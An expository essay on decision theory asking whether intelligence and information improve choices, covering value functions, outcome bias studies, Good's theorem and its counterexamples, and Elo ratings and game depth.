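# Do Intelligence and Knowledge Lead to Better Choices, and How Can "Better" Be Judged When Outcomes Are Unknown?

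## The claim, and what "better" can mean

People often assume that a more intelligent or better-informed agent makes better choices. They rely on this assumption when they consult a specialist, hire on test scores or vote for a candidate who seems clever. Economists and mathematicians have proved theorems about it for idealised decision-makers, philosophers have argued over it, and psychologists have tested parts of it with laboratory puzzles, forecasts and records of people's lives. Chess and other games provide some of the cleanest data, and researchers now also study the choices of AI systems.

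Any test of whether intelligence and knowledge lead to better choices has to grade those choices, but in most real decisions nobody can work out what each option was worth. If a woman turns down a job in another city, neither she nor anyone studying her can find out how her life would have gone had she taken it.

### Three claims in one

The assumption combines three claims, and one can be true when another is false. The first is that agents choose better when they have more information, meaning true evidence about the state of the world that they receive before choosing. The second is that, given the same evidence, more intelligent agents choose better. Intelligence here means the general ability to reason and learn, which psychologists measure in people with cognitive tests. The third and most ambitious claim is that knowledge or reasoning ability also gives agents wiser goals, not just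 better means to the goals they already have. A poisoner who studies chemistry becomes better at poisoning people, which supports the claim about information but not the claim about goals.

The claim about intelligence needs special care, because one influential definition settles it before any evidence comes in. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

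Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count more than complicated ones. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one complicated environment and badly everywhere else. It scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

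Legg and Hutter define a more intelligent agent as one that achieves its goals better on average. This works for their purpose, which was to compare people, dogs and machines on one scale, but the definition can't be used to test whether intelligence improves choices, because it assumes so from the start. It also leaves the goals open, since the reward comes from the environment, so it has no bearing on whether intelligent agents have wiser aims.

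Legg and Hutter discuss an alternative, a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. They see no conflict with their own view, because they treat these abilities as causes of success at reaching goals. But that causal link could be weak or absent in some kinds of decision, and a researcher can discover this only by measuring ability separately from success. Cognitive tests do this fairly well, though not perfectly, since psychologists trust them partly for predicting performance at school, which is itself a kind of success.

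### The true value of an option

Suppose that a fruit grower has to decide tonight whether to pick her crop or leave it to ripen for another week. A frost would ruin most of it. Her options, with their worth in thousands of dollars, look like this:

```
Pick tonight ....................................  6
Wait
  ├─ no frost
  │     ├─ ship the fruit to the city ........... 10
  │     └─ sell it at the farm gate .............  7
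  └─ frost: sell what is left for juice .........  1
```

If no frost is coming, picking tonight is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10. These numbers come from the *true value function*, which gives each option's actual value, counting all its consequences. *Regret* is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. A grower who picks tonight when no frost is coming has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4, whether or not she feels sorry. If frost is coming, picking is the best option and her regret is 0.

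Even in this small tree, the numbers depend on assumptions. Waiting is worth 10 only if the grower then ships the fruit. If she would sell it at the farm gate instead, waiting is worth 7 and the regret of picking tonight falls to 1. Anyone who fills in a value function therefore has to decide whether to assume the best later choices or the likely ones. Which choice is better can also depend on how long a period is counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round with one that earns 0.2 points a round while exploring for 80 rounds, then 1.0 a round after that. The quick agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Finally, measuring value in dollars assumes that the grower knows what she wants, and people can be uncertain about their aims.

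### Three senses of "best"

Suppose the grower's only evidence is a forecast that puts the chance of frost at one half. The usual way to rank options under uncertainty is by *expected utility*, the average worth of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Waiting has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, and picking tonight has 6. So picking is the best option on the available evidence, even if no frost comes and waiting turns out to be best. But if the grower has convinced herself, despite the forecast, that frost never comes this late, waiting is best by her own beliefs.

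Philosophers have based a theory of what people ought to do on each of these senses. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, distinguishes objectivism, on which an agent ought to do what is best given all the facts, from two kinds of "perspectivism", one relative to the agent's evidence and the other to the agent's beliefs. He quickly sets aside the belief-relative kind because it seems to let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, points out that ordinary speech uses all three senses for different purposes. People ask what would in fact have been best when they want to learn from a mistake, and what was reasonable on the evidence when they assess a doctor. They consider the person's own beliefs when they care about conscience, as with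 an officer who sincerely believes that carrying out a cruel order is his duty.

The belief-relative sense is a poor standard for grading choices because someone who acts consistently on foolish beliefs gets full marks. In this report, *decision quality* has the evidence-relative sense. It means how good a choice was given what could be known when the agent made it, regardless of how it turned out. This standard suits the claim about intelligence, where the evidence stays fixed and the reasoning varies. It suits the claim about information less well, because an agent who makes the best of very little evidence already has perfect decision quality, and more evidence cannot raise it. Any benefit from the extra evidence has to appear in the actual value of the chosen options.

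### Frank Jackson's drug case

A case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows most clearly how far the option that is in fact best can differ from the option that is best on the evidence. The case is now standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with it. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

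Jackson gave no numbers. *Moral Decision Guides* traces this type of case to Donald Regan and credits a version with numerical values to Michael Zimmerman. For illustration, let drug A be worth 8 for certain, the cure 10 and the killer −100.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 for certain |
| Drug B | 10 | −100 | −45 | 0 or 110 |
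| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 | 0 or 110 |

The expected utility of B is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45, and C's is the same. Jill knows that drug A is not the best drug, but it is still clearly the one to prescribe. Prescribing A guarantees a regret of 2, while prescribing either of the others carries an average regret of 55. With these numbers, Jill would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before B had a higher expected utility than A.

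The case also shows that the better choice is not always the option most likely to turn out best. Drug A is the better choice even though it has no chance of turning out best and drug B has an even chance.

Objectivists still hold that one ought to do what is in fact best, so if B happens to be the cure, Jill ought to give B. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson defended versions of this position, and *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) tentatively defends it for moral wrongness. Objectivists do not recommend gambling with the patient's life. They separate what Jill ought to do from what she would deserve blame for, and they agree that she would deserve blame for giving B or C.

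Kiesewetter replies that this leaves Jill with no way to reach the sensible choice. Objectivists had assumed that people could be guided by their justified beliefs about what is objectively best, but Jill justifiably believes that A is not best. Worse, a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If Jill believes that she ought to give the cure, and that giving A means not giving the cure, she must conclude that she ought not to give A. A consistent objectivist doctor would then have to take an even chance of killing the patient to cure a rash.

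Mason sides with the evidence-relative view but thinks the usual arguments for it are weaker than they look. An example alone does not establish the view, and Fred Feldman describes a case with the same structure and still insists on the option that is in fact best. The rule "do what is reasonable on the evidence" also fails to guide some people. Mason takes from Holly Smith the case of a doctor who knows the worst result of each treatment but none of the probabilities, and so cannot work out which option is best on the evidence. Kiesewetter concedes that advice is the hardest problem for the evidence-relative view. A colleague who walks in knowing that C is the cure will naturally tell Jill, "You ought to give C", although on that view A was the drug Jill ought to give a moment earlier.

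Much of this dispute is about the word "ought" rather than about conduct. According to *Moral Decision Guides*, virtually everyone, including Graham, accepts that a conscientious Jill would choose the safe drug. A researcher grading doctors can record both what a choice was actually worth and how good it was on the evidence, as long as they keep the two separate. Ranking doctors by how often they chose the best drug would put those who gambled first, because they would choose it half the time and those who chose the safe drug never would.

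### What an outcome can tell a judge

In practice, people who assess a decision seldom have either quantity, so they have to go by the outcome. Legg and Hutter give an example of how the outcome can mislead. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learnt to answer "yes", but on this round, unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may answer "no" and live, even though "yes" was the intelligent answer given what players knew.

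*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether people make that allowance. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some cases came in pairs that differed only in outcome. In one pair, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the pairs, the successful version was rated 0.70 points higher on average. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said they should not, but those seven still showed the bias in their ratings.

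Baron and Hershey also tested gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing has no hidden information about the outcome. A real physician, by contrast, may know things about the patient that a short description leaves out, so the students may have been judging reasonably in that case. In one gamble, a man chooses an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of his decision was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he passed up also affected the ratings. When he took the sure $200, his average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

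The last experiment is the most telling because, in half of its conditions, the better choice had the worse outcome. The subjects were 111 members of a class on thinking and decision-making, and 58 of them read about a fellow student who drew a card from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. A red card won $20. Winning from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, and losing is a reason to leave, so switching was a better choice after a loss than after a win. Yet of the 29 who read that the student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The other 53 subjects, who read about a student who began with the ordinary deck, also showed the bias.

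These samples were small, but the main result has been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a larger gap than in the original, though differences in design make the sizes hard to compare. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, a much smaller share than in the original, and they also showed the bias. The study used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. The preregistered *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested ratings of how ethical a decision was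 and did not find the original effect.

Baron and Hershey divide information into what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of the decision, but otherwise it is a clue to what the decision-maker knew or overlooked. Without other information, they consider it a reasonable first hypothesis that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a badly made decision. Their analysis therefore does not support the extreme view of some writers on management that outcomes are "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), a chapter in a guide to decision-making from the National Academies, the US science academies, quotes that phrase with some sympathy.

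A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a choice was made, but many outcomes together can be strong evidence. Suppose that half the physicians in a hospital choose carefully and half carelessly, that they see equally hard cases, and that careful choices succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. After one success, a judge who knows nothing else should raise the probability that the physician is careful from 50% to 57%. After one failure, the judge should lower it to 33%. Eight successes in ten cases raise it to 71%, and eighty in a hundred raise it above 99.9%. Researchers can use game records to measure how many outcomes it takes to reveal skill. If the judge already knows what the physician knew and how she reasoned, whether the patient lived adds no evidence about the quality of her decision.

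### Grading the process

If single outcomes are such weak evidence, the obvious alternative is to grade how people reach their decisions. The National Academies' guide proposes four marks of a good decision:

- **Factual competence:** the decision fits the facts, and the decision-maker has gathered and understood the relevant data.
- **Value competence:** it agrees with the values of the decision-maker, or of the organisation on whose behalf the decision-maker acts.
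- **Practicality:** it comes at the right time, and the people whose support it needs can accept it.
- **Adaptivity:** it allows for a change of course when facts, values or circumstances change.

The list corresponds only loosely to the three claims. Information and reasoning ability should both help with factual competence. Value competence requires a choice to match the decision-maker's existing values, so a ruthless organisation could satisfy it fully, and it doesn't test the claim about wiser aims. Practicality depends little on intelligence or on information about the options themselves, and even a brilliant analysis fails on it if it arrives a week late.

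Jill's choice shows that the size of the gains and losses matters as well as their probability. The guide's poker example is therefore wrong to describe the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. A player who pays $10 for a one-in-five chance at a $100 pot will lose four times out of five, but will gain an average of $10 per play.

The four marks can be used in an office because applying them doesn't require knowing the true value function. For the same reason, the marks alone can't establish that decisions with them are worth more than decisions without them. Testing that requires a standard to compare the decisions with. Since the true value is almost never available, every study has to use a stand-in: the known result of a solved game, a strong chess program's estimate, a rule that choices should not contradict one another, or what happened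 later.

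## Proofs about a single decision-maker: when free information helps

Mathematicians can prove results about the value of information without knowing what any option is really worth. They take an agent who already has probabilities and utilities, and calculate how much she should expect to gain from learning more before she chooses, using her own expected utility in place of the true value function. The main result, usually called Good's theorem, is that waiting for free information never lowers her expected utility, and raises it whenever she sees some chance of learning something that would make another option better than her present choice.

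Several people found the theorem independently. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s but never published it. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits the first published proof to Janina Hosiasson, whose 1931 paper in *Mind* also covered the choice between more and less informative evidence. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, but philosophers mostly cite I. J. Good's short 1967 note.

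### The proof

Suppose an agent thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6. Option A pays 10 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 4. Without further information, she chooses A because its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Before choosing, she can take a free test for state 1 that is right 80% of the time in either state.

Each cell in the table below gives the part of an option's expected utility that comes from cases with that result. For example, state 1 and a negative result occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and A then has a utility of 10.

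| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.48 × 10 = 4.80 | 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Option B | 0.56 × 4 = 2.24 | 0.44 × 4 = 1.76 | 4.00 |
| Better option in each column | 4.80 | 1.76 | 6.56 |

An agent who chooses now has to take one whole row, and the best row is worth 6. If she waits, she can take the better cell in each column, which gives her 6.56.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Let p(s, e) be the probability that the state is s and the evidence is e, and let u(a, s) be the worth of option a in state s.

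1. Choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ p(s, e) u(a, s). Call the option that achieves this maximum a*.
2. If the agent waits and learns e, she *conditionalizes*: her new probability for each state is her old probability of that state given e, which is p(s, e)/p(e). She then picks the best option by her new probabilities. Averaged over everything she might learn, waiting is worth Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ p(s, e) u(a, s).
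3. Whatever she learns, a* is still available, so the best option in each column is worth at least as much as a* in that column.
4. Adding up the columns shows that waiting is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more if some other option beats a* in at least one column.

In short, the average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. (The web essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a useful source of difficult cases, has this inequality the wrong way round.)

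The theorem is about averages, so the test can still do harm in some cases. In 12% of cases the state is 1 but the result is negative, so the agent gets 4 instead of the 10 she would have got without the test. In 32% of cases the negative result is right, and she gets 4 instead of nothing. The average net gain is 0.32 × 4 − 0.12 × 6 = 0.56. Even perfectly reliable information can lead to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so he stays in. If he learns that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so he goes. If it is windy, he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got by staying in.

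The same result appears on a graph of the value of the agent's best option against her probability for state 1. The graph is flat at 4 until the probability reaches 0.4, where A becomes the better option, and then climbs to 10. The test moves her from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the straight line between those two points on the graph passes above it at 0.6, at a height of 6.56. The graph of a best option is always convex like this because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, uses this shape to show that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another exactly when the first decision amounts to the second plus a separate decision whose payoff is added on. Having more options is not enough. If the agent also had an option that always paid 10, the test would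 be worthless to her.

### Expected by whom?

The expected value of 6.56 depends on the agent's belief that the test is 80% accurate. Suppose the test is really no better than a coin flip. She still expects 6.56, but she will choose A half the time and B half the time, whatever the state. Her expected value is then actually ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, less than the 6 she would have had with no test. The test has to be at least 69% accurate for following it to be better than ignoring it. An agent who knew the test was less accurate than that would ignore it and lose nothing.

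The theorem establishes that an agent with consistent probabilities should expect to do better with free information, not that better-informed agents actually do better. Her expectation is only as accurate as her probabilities. If they match the real frequencies, the expected gain is also the average gain over many such decisions. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn something, as Good later pointed out. For example, a friend who knows that the test is a coin flip would want the agent not to take it.

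### Comparing two sources

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if the second can be produced by *garbling* the first, which means adding random noise unrelated to the state of the world. Ye illustrates this in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* with two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Someone with the better forecast can reduce its accuracy to 80% by leaving it unchanged with probability 7/8 and reversing it with probability 1/8, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. They can therefore match any strategy based on the worse forecast, so they cannot be worse off. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if no added noise turns the first source into the second, the second is worth more in some decision.

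By this criterion a large random sample beats a small one, and a reliable witness beats an unreliable one. But many pairs of sources cannot be ranked, because each is better for some decisions. Take two new tests for the same agent. The first is always positive in state 1 and is positive half the time in state 2, so a negative result proves state 2. The second is always negative in state 2 and is negative half the time in state 1, so a positive result proves state 1. Which is better depends on how much option B pays:

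| | Worth if B pays 4 | Worth if B pays 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 6 | 8 |
| Test that can prove state 2 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Test that can prove state 1 | 6 | 8.6 |

When B's payoff is 4, the agent leans towards A, and only proof of state 2 is sure to change her mind. When B's payoff is 8, she leans towards B, and only proof of state 1 is sure to change her mind.

So if two agents have sources that cannot be ranked, the claim that the better-informed one chooses better has no clear meaning unless someone specifies the decision. A single number could rank every source, such as how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty on average, but Ye points out that a source that scores higher on that measure is not always the better one to have before a decision.

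### Learning must not change what the options are worth

A reader who enjoys suspense prefers a crime novel to a biography. If she first reads a summary of the novel's plot, she will prefer the biography and have a duller evening than if she had chosen without reading the summary. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts this case from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but uses it up by lighting it to make sure it is dry.

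The usual reply is that this information isn't free. Ye, for example, counts evidence as free only if neither gathering it nor its content affects the worth of any outcome. This reply saves the theorem but narrows it, since it also excludes medical results that frighten the patient. The novel is also a problem for the proof because the proof assumes that the probability that the reader will enjoy the book, given that the butler did it, is the same as the probability that she will enjoy it once she has learnt that he did. The first is high, since the book is equally exciting whoever the villain is, but the second is low, because she has also learnt that she knows. The proof also assumes that the agent's utilities stay fixed, so it doesn't cover learning about one's own values.

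### Looking must not be a clue to the state

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also describes an agent who must choose between a black box and a white box, and who may first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she predicted that he would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted that he wouldn't, and left the other box empty. He thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he does look, he will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which by his present estimate is worth 50 cents. So he does better not to look, even though looking is free.

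Whatever he sees outside, looking will raise his probability that she predicted he would look from one half to nearly one. In the proof, by contrast, an agent's possible probabilities after learning average out to the current ones, so the agent can never be sure beforehand which way they will move.

This reasoning belongs to causal decision theory, in which an agent should count only what her act would bring about. Under its rival, evidential decision theory, she should also treat the act as evidence about states she cannot affect. The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box. The agent may take the opaque box alone or also take a clear box that holds $1,000. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box and assumes the predictions are just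 as accurate for people who get this offer. A follower of evidential decision theory will refuse, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. Pettigrew reports a theorem by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad family of decision theories, Good's result holds only for one type of causal theory. The theorem leaves out what the act of looking itself reveals, so the window case does not contradict it.

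Few people ever meet such a predictor. A more common problem arises when other people notice that someone has looked and change their own behaviour. Game theory covers these cases.

### The agent must respond correctly

Neth points out that the proof requires an agent who updates her beliefs correctly and is certain that she will. In his example, Ann is about to bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and she may watch the first toss. Whichever side lands first, the correct probability that the second toss matches it is 2/3. She can decline to bet, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10.

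Without watching, Ann can expect no gain from any bet. If she watches and responds correctly, she will make the small bet, worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a dollar. But she suspects that she might read too much into one toss and make the large bet, which is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2 dollars. If she puts the chance of this at ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (Neth supposes that Ann's overconfidence would reach 90%, but the two bets look equally good at that level, so it must be slightly higher for the example to work.) A strong enough suspicion that she might make this mistake gives Ann a reason not to watch, even if she would never make it.

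Neth then assumes that an agent's mistakes are unrelated to which option is in fact best. He proves that if she doubts her future reasoning even slightly, there is some possible decision in which she should refuse free information. Such doubts can never make information worth more to her, though small ones often leave it worth having. He suggests that this explains why teachers mark papers without names, why investors avoid checking their shares every day, and why people refuse to listen to a manipulator even if everything he says is true. These explanations are plausible but untested.

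Imprecise perception can also make looking harmful. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. When the hand is at 53, a glance tells an observer only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3. If a bet on "even" costs 60 cents and pays $1, she buys it and loses. When the hand is at an even number, she buys the matching bet on "odd" and loses. If she had not looked, she would have thought "even" and "odd" equally likely and bought neither bet.

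The observer cannot correct for this, because she can't tell which observation she has made. If she knew that her evidence was exactly "52 to 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that philosophers dispute this, and that a principle as obvious as "look before you leap" should not depend on it. Another objection is that a glance would make the observer favour the middle position. Ahmed and Salow accept that looking is a good idea if she favours it strongly, but with suitably priced bets the problem remains as long as she gives each neighbouring position more than a 25% chance.

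### The probabilities must be precise

Sometimes the evidence seems too thin to support an exact probability. Pettigrew uses an example made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. An agent can bet that the next ball drawn will be black or yellow, or that it will be red or yellow, and a correct bet wins £1 million. The chance of winning is exactly 2/3 for black-or-yellow, but could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1 for red-or-yellow. A cautious agent who picks the bet with the highest guaranteed chance of winning will choose black-or-yellow.

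Now suppose someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black might be zero, so she will switch to red-or-yellow. She then wins only when a bet on red-or-yellow from the start would have won, so her guaranteed chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and by her own rule she should pay not to be told.

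Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that other rules have the same problem. Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with them. They find it compelling that rational agents can have imprecise beliefs, and also that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. To ease the conflict, they favour theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that sometimes require it, as the cautious rule does here. The statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Neth quotes, drew a stricter conclusion. They knew of only one type of theory under which an agent never pays to avoid free data, which is expected utility with a single precise set of probabilities. Neth replies that Ann follows that theory and still has reason to refuse free data.

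### Expected utility must be the right rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule that lets a rational agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it. She weights each improvement by a function of the probability p of doing at least that well, for example p², rather than by p itself. Ye applies this rule to two lotteries:

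| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.14 |

For lottery 2 the calculation is −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 = 0.14, so the agent prefers lottery 1. Suppose she can first learn whether the state is 3. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it isn't, the value of lottery 2 rises to 1.22 and that of lottery 1 only to 1.11, so she will switch to lottery 2. Learning would in effect replace lottery 1 with lottery 2, which she now values half as much, so she prefers not to learn.

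The proof fails here because it relies on improving the choice in each column separately and then adding up the columns. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that picks the best tax system for each US state separately. The result is at least as good as any uniform system if the government cares only about total income, but it may prefer a uniform system if it also cares about equality across the country. An agent who dislikes risk similarly cares about how her outcomes are spread across the columns.

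Many writers count this as an objection to Buchak's rule, and according to Neth she also regards it as a serious problem. A bookmaker who knew the agent's preferences could charge the agent for choosing without the information. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies to this argument, including that no such bookmakers exist. They also argue that defenders of expected utility cannot take the value of free evidence for granted, because the two sides disagree about whether its likely gains outweigh the risk that a little evidence will move an agent's beliefs away from the truth.

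### Deciding on a plan beforehand

Ye offers a replacement for Good's theorem that covers many of these failures. An agent should prefer the more informative of two free sources, in Blackwell's sense, if she is certain that she will follow whichever available plan seemed best beforehand. The more informative source allows every plan that the other allows, and usually some more, so the best plan it allows is at least as good.

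Buchak's agent can learn whether the state is 3 and still take lottery 1, as she had planned, so learning doesn't leave her worse off. Ann can plan to make the small bet and never the large one. Planning can even make the clock useful. Ye considers a version with four positions, in which the observer correctly identifies what she has seen 80% of the time. On average, she loses 40 cents if she bets as her impression suggests and gains 20 cents if she plans to bet against it.

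But the agent has to keep to the plan after it has stopped looking best to her. Some philosophers and economists think that a rational person does this. Others think that she should choose whatever looks best to her at the time, and take this into account when she decides whether to look at the evidence. Ye does not take a side, and claims only that more evidence is better for people who are certain they will keep to their plans. The principle does not cover the spoiled novel, because Ye excludes evidence that changes how much outcomes are worth, or the predictor, because Ye sets aside cases where the state depends on the act. It also does not help an agent who mistakes a coin flip for an 80% test. By her estimates, following the test is the best plan, and keeping to it will earn her 5 instead of 6.

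### The cost of thinking

Information is rarely free, so Pettigrew subtracts the utility lost in gathering it from the expected gain, then compares the result with the expected utility of other uses of the agent's time, such as making a sandwich.

An agent can also revise her probabilities without a new observation, by thinking through what she already knows. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic", and Skyrms extends the theorem to them. He assumes only that the agent trusts her thinking, however it works. This means that if she supposes that thinking will leave her 70% sure of something, then on that supposition she is 70% sure of it now. Under this assumption, free thinking never lowers her expected utility. Of these proofs, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that intelligence improves choices, but it does not apply to an agent who suspects that her reasoning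 tends towards whatever she would like to believe.

Thinking also takes time, and as Neth remarks, nobody should think for long before braking at a red light. Suppose, for example, that each round of thought works like an independent run of the 80% test from the first example and costs 0.5. The first round is worth 0.56, so the agent should think. If the result is positive, her probability for state 1 rises to 86%. A negative second result would only bring it back to 60%, where A is still the better option, so she should stop and choose A. If the first result is negative, her probability falls to 27%. A positive second result would then bring her back to A, so another round is worth 0.73 and she should think again. After two negative results, she should stop and choose B. If she thinks again whenever the results cancel out, this policy earns her 6.19 on average after costs, compared with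 6 for not thinking. If each round cost 1, she should not start.

An agent can stop too early if she stops as soon as the next round isn't worth the effort. After a positive first result, one more round is worth nothing because it cannot change her choice. But two more rounds could both come out negative and move her to B, and that possibility is worth 0.16. If rounds take little enough effort, she should continue even though the next one is worthless by itself.

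An agent with limited time cannot do all these calculations either, because working out the value of further thought also takes time. At some point she has to rely on a rule of thumb, and she may reasonably settle on an option that is not the best on her evidence. A judge who looks only at the final choice would mark her down even though she stopped deliberating at the right time. Deliberating for too long can be worse than stopping too soon. A fruit grower who is still comparing forecasts when the frost arrives has, in effect, chosen to leave her crop on the trees.

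## Theory of games: room for different choices, and knowledge that harms

Further thought also doesn't help when there is no better choice to find, and greater ability can improve a choice only where someone less able would have chosen worse. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), careful play guarantees either player at least a draw, so two careful players always draw. A chess champion would do no better against a careful ten-year-old than another careful ten-year-old would.

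Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Their work bears on how much difference ability can make and whether players can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. They have also found that knowledge and careful reasoning can leave people worse off once others respond to them, even though by Good's theorem both should help an ideal agent who decides alone.

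### How much room a game leaves for skill

The number of possible games or strategies is a poor guide to how much skill can matter. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, put the number of different strategies for noughts and crosses above 10^567, where a strategy is a complete plan for every position. Yet a child can learn one that never loses. Or suppose two people take turns naming a digit until they have named a hundred, then toss a coin to decide who wins. They can name the digits in 10^100 ways, but skill makes no difference.

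Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, object to computer scientists' measures for a different reason. Those measures describe how fast the work of solving a game grows as the board gets larger, so they cannot compare two board sizes of the same game. They also don't suit chess, which makes no sense on a board of arbitrary size. Cauwet and colleagues prefer to look at the results of players of different strengths.

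The usual scale of playing strength is the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91. After each game, both ratings move by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a multiple of 20, a player rated 400 points above an opponent gains about 2 points for a win and drops about 18 for a loss.

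*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that a rating has meaning only within a particular pool of players. If everyone in the pool started to play equally badly, the ratings would not show the decline. A high rating is therefore good evidence that someone chooses better moves than her opponents, but not that her moves are close to the best available.

Cauwet and colleagues define the *depth* of a game as the largest number of players who could stand in a line so that each beats the next at least 60% of the time. On the Elo scale, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. They estimate a depth of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for draughts, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker.

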